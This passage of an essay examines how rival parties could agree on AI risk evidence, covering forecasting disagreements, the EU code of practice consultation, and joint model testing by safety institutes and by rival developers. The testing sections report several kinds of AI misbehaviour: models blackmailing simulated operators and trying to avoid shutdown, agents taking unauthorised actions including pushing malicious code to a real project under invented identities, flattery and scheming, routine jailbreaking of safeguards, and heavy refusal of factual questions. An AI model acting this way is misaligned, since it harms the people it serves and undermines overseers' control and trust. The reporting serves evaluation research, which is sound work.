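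Their long-run expectations explain more. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work (the medians were 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 in the concerned group. Sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robotics would lag behind, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely.

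The institute also asked how likely a wider set of bad outcomes was over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The groups' estimates were fairly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period. The disagreement therefore seems to be partly about timing. The groups could also expect quite different outcomes despite their similar totals, because the wider set includes outcomes much milder than extinction.

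The two groups also had different standards of proof. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and wanted to see real systems behave dangerously. They thought extinction was improbable because many things would have to go wrong for it to happen. Concerned participants thought survival was improbable, since living alongside something much smarter would require many things to go right. Nothing an evaluator could measure by 2030 would settle which outcome to treat as improbable.

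I don't think these last two explanations can be fully separated, because someone who distrusts long theoretical arguments will also tend to expect slower change.

Theory doesn't guarantee agreement here either. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's result that perfectly rational people must agree if they start from identical prior beliefs and know each other's current ones. The assumption of identical priors is contested, and Blake and Yael clearly didn't have the same priors.

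Differences in moral values seem to matter less. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what prominent AI optimists and pessimists said on the Lex Fridman podcast and found that they disagreed mostly about causes and predictions. This is weak evidence, because guests may argue about predictions in public even when something else divides them.

Some of the gap may also come from asking for a single probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a die with a star on one side and three other sides that might have one. The chance of a star is 1/6 if you count only what you know, and 4/6 if you count everything you can't rule out. With the same evidence about AI, a sceptic who wants demonstrations could be giving the first kind of estimate and a worried theorist the second.

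### Agreeing on a test result

The participants sometimes read the same result in opposite ways. The clearest example is a question about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten participants said such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of dangerous systems to come.

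Who announces the result also matters. If well-known AI alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned group would too, but the median sceptic's view would not change. Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. This supports the rule in joint fact-finding that the parties should choose the experts together, before anyone knows the findings.

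Choosing a test together can lead to a less relevant test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of an adversarial collaboration between rival theories of consciousness, warns that a test for which every theory can make a prediction may be peripheral to what the theories are about. An AI evaluation that every developer and critic accepts could have the same weakness.

Later results have not shown which group to believe, either. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. The institute's article *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

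These findings come from only 22 people, whom the institute picked because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most regulators or members of the public. The rankings of many cruxes could be due to chance. The forecasts were also unstable. The concerned group's median forecast if two escalating AI disasters occurred before 2030 was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the hour-long one. Participants were poor judges of what would change their forecasts. Concerned participants often said that new policies would barely change theirs, yet some lowered them during the project because of new policies.

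The study was also a hard test, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 and the participants had no decision to make together. A joint test could plausibly settle a much narrower question, such as whether a particular model can break into a company's network. People may also be able to act on the answer without agreeing on the overall risk. One sceptic considered even a 1% risk high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity.

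## Consultation before the decision: the European code of practice

Unlike the forecasters, a government that plans to regulate AI has a decision to make, and it must choose when to consult other people. Officials can ask while the question is still open, or they can invite comments on a nearly finished proposal. Supporters of joint fact-finding prefer the first and often hope that it will build trust. There is reasonably good evidence that people feel more fairly treated when they are consulted early, but the evidence that they then trust the officials more is weaker. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which about 1,000 participants discussed in 2024 and 2025, is a large example of early consultation, but it doesn't settle whether consulting early builds trust.

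### Heard before, heard after, not heard

Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested the effect of timing in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). An experimenter set undergraduates a work goal. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some gave it afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and some gave no opinion. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest. Those who spoke afterwards rated it less fair, but still fairer than did those who gave no opinion.

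Early consultation therefore seems to help for two reasons. People like having a chance to influence the result, which would explain why speaking before the decision was better than speaking after it. They also seem to value a hearing for its own sake, since the students who spoke afterwards had no influence but still liked the procedure better than those who did not speak. This makes consultations hard to judge from outside, because participants may report that a process was fair even though it changed nothing. The experiment was also a mild test, because the students had little to lose and no particular reason to distrust the experimenter.

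People may support a decision more if they believe the public helped make it, even if they took no part themselves. *The Effects of Public Participation*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2008 review of environmental decision-making, describes an experiment by Arvai (2003). He gave 378 people the same information about the risks and benefits of a nuclear generator that NASA had decided to use in space exploration. He told some of them that experts had planned the mission, and the others that the planners had relied equally on experts and on active public participation. The second group supported the decision more strongly, thought better of the process, and were keener on similar missions in future, though both groups ranked the generator's risks similarly.

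Mentioning public participation made people more willing to accept a risk without making them think it was smaller. They had not participated themselves and could not check how good the participation had been. A regulator or developer could presumably gain some of the same acceptance by making a weak consultation sound good.

Giving reasons can help too. Bies reports in *Beyond 'Voice'* that a decision-maker's justification for a decision affects how fair people think the procedure was, independently of whether they had a say. This is useful for anyone running a large consultation, who will have to reject most suggestions but can explain why.

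### Fairness, trust and quality

A participant can think a procedure was fair and still distrust the agency that ran it, and neither opinion shows whether the decision was good. Research summarised by Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) in *An integrative framework* finds that fair procedures matter more for what people think of the institution, while fair outcomes matter more for how satisfied they are with the result. A company that loses an argument in a fair consultation might therefore think well of the regulator and still dislike the rule.

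The National Academies' *Practice*, another chapter of the 2008 review, explains why fairness might lead to trust. When people are uncertain, they use the fairness of a process to judge whether they can trust its result. This is sensible for people who cannot check the result themselves, and almost no one outside a frontier developer can. But a fair process can still reach the wrong answer if the people in it lack the relevant facts.

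Some of the better evidence from real decisions comes from the EPA. It normally writes a proposed rule and then takes comments, but it has sometimes negotiated the rule with the interested parties first. Langbein (2005) compared eight negotiated rules with six conventional ones, using interviews and surveys of 152 participants. The negotiated rules got better ratings on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the scientific analysis. Both groups of participants were equally likely to think some party had too much influence. The negotiators tended to think this had affected only the process, while the others more often thought it had affected the rule itself, and more often named the EPA as the party responsible. However, the negotiated rules ended up in court as often as the conventional ones.

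Researchers found something similar when they compared 20 estuaries in a federal programme of participatory planning with 10 outside it. People in the programme reported more trust and fairness, but they did worse on a measure of whether they cooperated. It may be easier to change attitudes than behaviour, or the programme may have taken on the harder estuaries. Neither comparison assigned cases at random, so this is difficult to settle.

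The committee found no general trade-off between making decisions popular and making them well, though officials sometimes worry that public involvement creates one. Involvement clearly seems to have helped in one case the committee cites, where the US Department of Energy credited a group of stakeholders with saving it more than $2 billion on the clean-up of a nuclear weapons facility. Most of the evidence on quality is weaker because it consists of participants' opinions. The committee warns of a halo effect, in which someone who likes one thing about a process also rates everything else about it highly.

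### Trust in 239 cases

Beierle and Cayford (2001), in *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation*, avoided surveys by using published accounts of 239 cases of public involvement in US environmental decisions. Researchers read each account and scored it low, medium or high on five goals. Beierle and Cayford then dropped any score that was little more than a guess. These are the percentages of cases at each level, among those with a usable score:

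| Goal | Low | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Educating participants | 9% | 15% | 77% |
| Improving the decision's quality | 18% | 14% | 68% |
| Resolving conflict | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| Incorporating public values | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Building trust in institutions | 41% | 14% | 45% |

Trust had by far the weakest results, with nearly as many failures as successes. Only 86 of the accounts had enough information about trust to be scored, and Beierle and Cayford found that their set leaned somewhat towards successful cases, so the true record could be worse. In many of these processes, people seem to have learned a lot and improved the decision without coming to trust the agency.

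About half the cases were what Beierle and Cayford call dispute resolution, meaning negotiations, mediations or other small groups that sought consensus. These more intensive processes outperformed hearings, workshops and ordinary advisory committees on all five goals, although for trust the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.054). They are probably the closest comparison, because the National Academies put joint fact-finding in the same broad class as negotiated rule-making.

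The benefits rarely reached people who hadn't taken part. Small groups were less likely to consult the wider public, and some reached agreement by avoiding contentious issues or people. In 36% of the 73 dispute resolution cases where the parties resolved their conflict, they had made this easier by excluding certain groups, losing dissenters or leaving out difficult issues.

Leaving the wider public out sometimes caused trouble later. Following a 1990 law, the EPA negotiated rules for cleaner petrol with business, environmental and public interest groups. Many of these groups were old opponents, but they found a solution that seemed cheaper and more satisfying than the usual process would have produced. But nobody had consulted drivers, who would have to pay for it. Drivers at a hearing in Milwaukee were furious about what they saw as a process rigged by insiders. Near Rochester, New York,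 a task force of 11 stakeholders agreed on a plan to control the local deer population, with minimal input from anyone else. Opponents got a court injunction that delayed the plan, and two households that supported it received fake pipe bombs as threats.

A few developers, regulators and safety researchers could agree on an AI evaluation and then find that other people reject it. After months of working on the problem together, they would have good reason to trust each other, but the public would know only that they had met.

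### When consultation lowers trust

The 2008 review also concluded that participation, when done well, "can enhance trust and understanding among parties", as quoted in FAS's *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*. But when done poorly, it "has done more harm than good", according to the summary in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Research Council* (2008).

According to the National Academies, people who believe a process has not considered their important values tend to trust it less, and the conflict tends to get worse. Some participants from low-income and minority communities felt that advisory committees had diluted their voices, and preferred public meetings, where businesses and other interests were less likely to drown them out. Public meetings are among the least successful formats on Beierle and Cayford's measures, so a process that works better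 on average can still be worse for the people with the least power.

This seems to conflict with the student experiment, in which people who spoke too late to matter still felt better treated than people who did not speak. A likely explanation is that the students who spoke late knew the goal was already set. People who attend a public consultation usually expect to affect the decision, and they may feel cheated when they learn that they couldn't have. If so, officials can avoid some of the damage by being honest at the start about how much participants can affect. An earlier National Research Council report had advised organisers to tell participants about any constraints on using the results.

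An early consultation may also end too soon for participants to consider the latest information. With AI, this could happen within months. The committee therefore qualifies the usual advice to involve the public "early and often". Different stages may need different people, and a broad group is particularly important when formulating the problem and interpreting the findings.

Late consultation can cause problems for governments too. Brookings' *When public participation strengthens and weakens democratic governance* explains that consulting late often gives organised minorities a veto in practice. The article recommends using participation early, to define the problem and clarify the trade-offs.

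### Drafting the code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was a large attempt to follow this sort of advice. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets transparency and copyright rules for providers of general-purpose AI models. Some models are so capable or widely used that they could carry what the Act calls systemic risk, and their providers must also assess and reduce that risk. The code was meant to spell out how. It is voluntary, but following it gives providers a convenient way to show that they comply with the Act.

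The European Commission's AI Office convened the consultation. Since August 2026 it has also had the power to enforce these rules on new models. The Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) describes how the office organised the work. It issued an open call for participants on 30 July 2024, and nearly 1,000 joined the opening meeting on 30 September, including model providers, companies that build products on their models, industry bodies, rightsholders, civil society groups and academics. The office divided them into four working groups and appointed the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had expressed interest. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. There were 13 of them by the end, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

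The first draft came out in mid-November 2024. The experts based it on a consultation open to all kinds of stakeholders and a workshop for model providers, according to The Internet of Things' *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The consultation had drawn more than 430 responses. The working groups discussed the draft the following week. A second draft came out on 19 December, with a feedback survey, and a third on 11 March 2025. In each round, participants could comment at the meetings or in writing within two weeks.

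The Commission had planned to publish the final code from May 2025. It came out on 10 July, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports, about three weeks before the Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply. The Commission's March timetable included no draft for comment between the third and the final one. On the day of publication, the AI Office thanked the participants, told them that the code was out and gave them links to it, in a message that CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces.

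The code's participants had no vote on the final text, unlike the parties on the Guadalupe River, who ratified their own agreement. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, were to assess the text, and the Commission could then approve it.

### Who could change the text

The consultation was early and fairly open compared with an ordinary public comment period. Participants could contribute before anyone had written a draft, and they saw three drafts before the final version. If they objected to something in the first draft, they could find out a month later whether the chairs had changed it.

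The consultation was not early for every decision, though. Participants joined before the chairs had written the code but after the EU had passed the Act. They could argue about how a developer should assess systemic risk, but the law had already settled which companies would have to do it. The AI Office also did not delegate every decision to the experts. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, and the AI Office was developing the template itself. It showed participants its preliminary ideas and took their feedback until 31 January 2025, but the Commission would adopt the final template.

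Participants in the drafting could influence the code only by persuading the chairs. In full joint fact-finding, they would also have helped choose the chairs. The AI Office instead appointed independent experts, which gave some protection against lobbying, but participants who distrusted the Commission still had to trust its choice.

Model providers had an additional way to persuade the chairs. The Commission considered providers the "main addressees" of the code and invited them to separate workshops with the chairs in every drafting round. The first took place on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft. In January and March 2025, the timetable put the workshops in the week after the working groups met, just before a plenary that summarised the round. Providers could therefore respond to what the other participants had said, but those participants had less time to reply. Representatives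 of the member states also met separately with the chairs.

There is a decent argument for the workshops. Providers know things about their models and costs that nobody else knows, they have to carry out the measures, and some might speak more freely without their critics in the room. But they can also exaggerate the difficulty of a measure more easily when nobody present has a reason to challenge them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that the process gave the big model providers privileged access.

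The Commission said that the AI Office was ensuring that the workshops were transparent. The National Academies say that a broadly transparent process can include some private meetings, but that the public finds these harder to accept from an organisation with a reputation for secrecy. In this case, the developers probably had that reputation more than the AI Office did.

Having so many participants may have increased the providers' advantage. A large company can assign lawyers and engineers to a long draft and send detailed comments within two weeks, while a small charity may have only one person, who also has other work. Without help, the charity has less chance of changing the text. The National Research Council has recommended that organisers arrange technical help for affected parties who lack the capacity to take part effectively, from sources those parties trust.

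### Outside evaluators in the final text

The final code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. According to PPC Land's *EU publishes final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these are models that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, or that the Commission designates because of their capabilities and reach.

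The external evaluation provision is the part of this chapter most relevant to narrowing the gap between what developers and outsiders know. A company that signs the chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to running its own tests. The main exceptions are for two cases. In the first, the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already gone through the process. In the second, the company looked for suitable evaluators early enough but failed to appoint any.

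Both exceptions seem reasonable. Repeating every test for a minor update would be wasteful, and there may not be enough qualified evaluators for all the models that need them. But the developer makes the initial judgement in each case, and it has most of the evidence about whether two models are similar. It also appoints the evaluators. In the World Bank ombudsman's noise dispute, an expert chosen by one side satisfied neither. The code asks for evaluators to be independent and qualified, which should help, but people who distrust the developer have no part in choosing them.

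### Who signed, and what that says about trust

Most of the leading Western developers signed the code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act.

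Rightsholders were unhappy for the opposite reason. A coalition of organisations from Europe's creative industries said that its members had engaged in good faith and that the outcome still failed to address their main concerns. This looks like the situation in which consultation lowers trust, because the members took part from early on and felt that it made no difference. It could also be the reaction that Brockner and Wiesenfeld's distinction would predict from any group that wanted a stricter text and didn't get it. A public statement about the result doesn't show whether the members think less of the AI Office than before.

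The signatures are also a poor measure of trust. A company might sign because it found the process fair, because the code is the simplest way to show compliance, or because regulators and customers might think badly of it for staying out. Meta's refusal is just as hard to interpret. As a model provider, Meta was entitled to attend the separate workshops, so it had better access to the chairs than most participants, but it still rejected the code. It might have objected to any code with similar content, however the AI Office had consulted it.

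Measuring the consultation's effect on trust would require knowing how much participants trusted the AI Office and the developers before and after it, and having a comparison group. The AI Office ran one process and admitted every eligible applicant, so it left out no similar organisations to compare them with. Participants had also chosen to apply, and others who expected the AI Office to ignore them may not have applied. Even a clear rise in trust between September 2024 and July 2025 could have come from something else that happened in those ten months.

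Researchers could still test parts of the question by repeating Arvai's experiment. They could show people the same extract from the code and tell only half of them that 1,000 stakeholders had taken part. They could tell another group about the separate workshops as well, to see whether the fuller description reduces people's confidence. This would measure the public's reaction but provide little evidence about the participants.

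Deliberative polls offer a better design for studying the people who take part. The organisers choose people at random, give them balanced briefings, let them question experts in small groups, and interview them before and after. In some studies they also interviewed a control group that did not deliberate. Participants learned a good deal and often changed their opinions, although they were as likely to become more polarised as less. The organisers of a deliberative poll on AI could ask participants at both interviews how much they trust regulators and developers.

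Research on public decision-making in general has the same gap. Lerman (2026), in *Toward a Framework & Evidence for Innovation in Co-Governance*, discusses new projects that bring communities into state and local government decisions. She thinks they could rebuild trust in democracy but says they still need to be studied systematically.

The code's participants also had a different task from the parties in joint fact-finding. They discussed what developers should assess and report, and did not have to agree on what any particular model could do. The procedure did not give them access to a model's internals, unpublished test results or a developer's incident records. A critic who doubted a company's safety claims at the opening meeting could help write better rules for checking them, but would have got no new evidence from the process about whether the claims were true.

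## Joint tests by government institutes and by rival developers

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, which study the risks of advanced AI for their governments, tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, before the public could use them. People helping to draft the European code in the same months got no access to models through that work. Institutes from other countries joined the US and UK institutes in a series of shared exercises, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. All of these tests were joint in the sense that the testers worked together, but joint fact-finding is more demanding because its participants start out on opposite sides.

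### Two models before release

Before Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024 and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, the institutes tested both models and told each developer what they found. NIST, which houses the US institute, lists four areas of testing in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards (the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests). NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists only the first three. NIST says the institutes had a limited period of access to each model.

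The institutes spent some of their time making sure that they did not underestimate Sonnet. According to their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first tried the tests on a practice set of tasks and looked for faults that might have lowered the model's performance. They fixed the prompts and the software environment before running the full set. Many of the tests treated the model as an agent. A program sent it a task and a list of tools, carried out the command it proposed and returned the result, repeating this until the model finished or ran out of steps.

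Each institute ran its own tests, and compared the new model with several that were already available:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model, November | o1 | Best reference model, December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US: cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" cybersecurity challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving AI models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
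| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In cybersecurity, the two institutes ranked the models differently. On the US challenges, Sonnet came slightly behind the best reference model and o1 came ten points ahead. On the UK challenges, Sonnet was ahead and o1 was ten points behind. The US institute used 40 public challenges and the UK institute used 47 of its own choosing, 32 of them private, so the results don't contradict each other. But someone who saw only the US scores would have reached a different conclusion about which model was better at hacking than someone who saw only the UK scores.

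The samples were also small. Sonnet trailed by only one challenge on the US set. A score of 35% on 40 challenges has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, calculated by the technical report's method.

Comparing the November results with the December ones is even harder. The reference models for o1 were o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same four models the institutes had covered in November. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% at improving AI models in November, but the best reference score in December was 49%. Either the US institute left the upgraded Sonnet out of the December comparison, or the model scored at least eight points lower the second time. The best score on the UK's apprentice challenges rose from 36% to 46%. NIST does not explain either change in its summaries.

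The institutes disclosed some reasons their scores might be misleading. They had tuned their agents to work well with Sonnet, which could put the other models at a disadvantage. The version of o1 they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers, so they changed the prompts and added ways for the agent to recover from errors. They thought a version with fewer of these faults might do better. They also spent much less on each task than a person would have charged to do it, so a determined user with more money might get better results from the model.

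The clearest finding was that both institutes could get round Sonnet's safeguards with jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse). The US institute succeeded in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, and the UK institute could routinely do so using public and private ones. Both noted that this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems.

However, the institutes warned readers not to treat the Sonnet results as a sign of whether the model was safe to release. The UK institute, one of the two partners, also chose not to publish its biology findings for either model. There is an obvious security reason to withhold them, but readers therefore can't see its results on one of the most serious risks.

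### One test, three institutes

Several governments' institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024, and ran a first exercise that October and November to learn how to test models together. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the US, UK and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They chose some easy tests that leading models had nearly mastered, because they were studying the procedure, not the model.

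One test consisted of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore measured a score of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The institutes shared their code, read each other's transcripts, and found that the gap came from limits on the length of the model's reasoning and from how each program picked the final answer out of the text. After they corrected for this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

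On a reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The model scored 73.3% with the UK's prompt, 77.5% with Singapore's and 82.7% with the US's. The US team gave the model detailed instructions, asked it to reason first, and spent longer improving the prompt.

The scoring rule suggests how a prompt could matter so much. The test uses an F1 score, which combines precision (here, the share of the words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer) and recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model included):

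F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the correct answer is "June 1997" and the model writes "They met in June 1997". Recall is 100%, but precision is only 40% (two words out of five), so the F1 score is 57%. A prompt that asks for short answers can therefore raise the score without improving the model's reading comprehension.

For a joint test to be useful, then, the testers have to agree on more than the questions. If a regulator had set a limit of 80% on some dangerous capability, the US team would have reported that Llama was over it, and the other two teams would have reported that it was under. Testers need to use the same prompts, or at least record the differences. They also need the same scaffolding, which is the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working on a task. And they have to agree on scoring, limits on answer length, and settings such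 as temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The Guadalupe River experts similarly needed common measures to compare flood-control plans.

The network discussed having institutes register their methods before testing and agree on how to report negative results. Both suggestions resemble the early steps of joint fact-finding.

### Languages, agents and judges

In the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025, the institutes tested whether models' safeguards worked outside English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that they translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models in ten languages. Safeguards in other languages tended to be slightly weaker than in English, usually by no more than 10 to 15%, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. An AI model graded the answers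 and people checked its grades. The institutes found that these human checks were still necessary, especially for subtle harms.

They changed the method for the third exercise, which they published in July 2025. They used two AI judges instead of one and hid the judges' verdicts from the human graders, who might otherwise have copied them. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this exercise the network's largest so far. It tested agents in two strands.

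Singapore led a strand of tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. The two agents passed on average 46% and 23% of the time, but these rates reflect both safety and competence. An agent could fail some harmless tasks because it could not use the tools, while on others its incompetence could look like caution. One agent did eight points better in Farsi than in English on leaks of sensitive information. The Canadian team, which graded the Farsi results, thought the agent was probably just worse at following an attacker's instructions in Farsi. If so, the agent will become less safe in Farsi as it gets better at the language.

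The grading was uncertain too. The better AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans. In some tasks, an agent started on a malicious request and then stopped to ask a question, which the humans counted as a failure and some judges counted as a pass. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The French team reports an English pass rate of 60% for one agent, while the Canadian team reports 57.1% for the same agent. The teams may have differed in how they treated answers that nobody could grade.

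For the cybersecurity strand, the UK institute, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models, which they called E and F, on two sets of hacking challenges. They started with identical settings and then changed one setting at a time. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that these three did the testing.

Temperature had the clearest effect. On one set of challenges, raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 caused Model E to try about 2.4 times as many distinct commands but lowered its average score by 39%. Model F was much less sensitive, perhaps because its other settings already limited its randomness. Seah and colleagues swap the two models in their closing recommendations, writing that Model F's accuracy fell. This small slip could lead another evaluator to choose the wrong settings. In the fraud and leakage strand, the Korean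 institute found that temperature made no significant difference to a third model.

Errors in the test setup caused some of the failures. One challenge told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's, so the scores may understate what the models could do. A single evaluator who never shared transcripts might easily have blamed the model.

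### Which governments get the models

The network now has ten members and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance covers the problems that arose in the exercises, such as how to make scores comparable and how to get a model's best performance. The members have not yet agreed on best practice for evaluating agents.

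The UK institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US helped to lead the first exercise but is not among the participants listed for the second or third, although the third used CAISI's version of one set of hacking challenges. The US still belongs to the network, however. CAISI hosted a meeting of its members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST (2026) promised that it would keep advocating for US interests in the network.

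Testing together has not given the members equal access to unreleased models. The models the network has named in its exercises are open ones that any institute can download. The US and UK institutes, however, have separate agreements with developers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes tested a system for blocking jailbreaks on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that government researchers received versions from several stages of development, along with internal security information, and that Anthropic changed its defences as a result.

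In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong, citing a report in the Financial Times. Anthropic gave only selected US organisations access to the model because it believed people could misuse the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology. It had also restricted Mythos 5 to US organisations, but had still let the UK institute test it. The British government said the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic, and neither side said whether the institute would get access to Mythos 5.1 later.

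An earlier test may have made Anthropic more cautious, though Ticong does not claim that it did. A few weeks before, the UK institute had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's safeguards. Anthropic accepted that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, and it paused some outside cybersecurity tests. Evaluators can now put other people at risk, so developers have a better reason to refuse access than they had in 2024.

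Whatever the reason was, the developer decided whether the UK institute had access, and the institute could lose it between one model and the next. The Health Effects Institute, by contrast, had a signed memorandum that secured its analysts' access to the air pollution data until they finished the work.

Developers have no such control over a model that anyone can download. In 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to UK AISI's summary, Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models.

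### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In early summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. They published separate reports on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside its models, such as filters for dangerous requests, so the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies also gave results for their own models, so the two reports cover the same six models.

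Anthropic's researchers looked mostly for bad tendencies, including flattery, willingness to help with misuse, and attempts to avoid shutdown or undermine human oversight. They placed the models in simulated situations, often with another AI model playing the user. They concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. They were more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because both models were too willing to help simulated users with harmful plans. All the models except o3 had some problem with flattery. Every model from both companies at least sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator when the scenario gave it a strong incentive and a clear opportunity.

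OpenAI's researchers tested whether the models put a developer's instructions above a user's, resisted jailbreaks, avoided making up facts, and schemed against the people they were working for. They reported that the Claude models did best at handling conflicting instructions, slightly ahead of o3, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. The researchers attributed part of the difference in jailbreak results to mistakes by the automatic grader. On hard factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. The two OpenAI reasoning models answered more often but also made more things up.

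The two reports describe the same models quite differently. In Anthropic's report, o3 is among the best behaved of the six models, but in OpenAI's own report it states more falsehoods than Claude. Claude seems overcautious in OpenAI's factual test and too eager to please in Anthropic's conversations. The companies measured different things and had not agreed on common prompts or scoring, so their findings are compatible, but neither company confirmed the other's results. Anthropic also cautioned that its researchers knew their own models much better than OpenAI's and had not aimed for an exact comparison.

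The exercise was still useful. Each company published unflattering results about its own models as well as its rival's, which makes both reports more credible, and each ran tests that the other had not designed. But the companies chose which models to include, and the public could already use all of them. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, between the testing and the reports, so Anthropic did not test it. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had improved on flattery, made-up facts and misuse, but the exercise gave readers no outside evidence for this.

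Neither company seems to have published a second round since. A later assessment of four developers relied on an outside evaluator, METR, instead of having rivals test each other.

### Competition law and secrecy

Rival developers who want to test each other's models may worry about breaking competition law. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that this worry can discourage useful cooperation even if it is legally unfounded. He names possible grounds for a complaint in the United States, including limiting output, dividing up the market, and sharing commercially sensitive information. Until 2024, the two federal competition agencies had joint guidelines acknowledging that collaboration between competitors could benefit consumers. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

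The legal risk probably depends on what the companies do with the results. Two companies that test each other's public models and publish what they find give their competitors little that a customer couldn't learn. An agreement not to release models that fail the test would be much more useful for safety, but it would also look more like an agreement to limit output. Felstead suggests that Congress could pass laws modelled on existing ones for joint research and information sharing, or that regulators could issue guidance. A government institute can avoid part of the problem, because each developer shares its model with the institute rather than with a rival.

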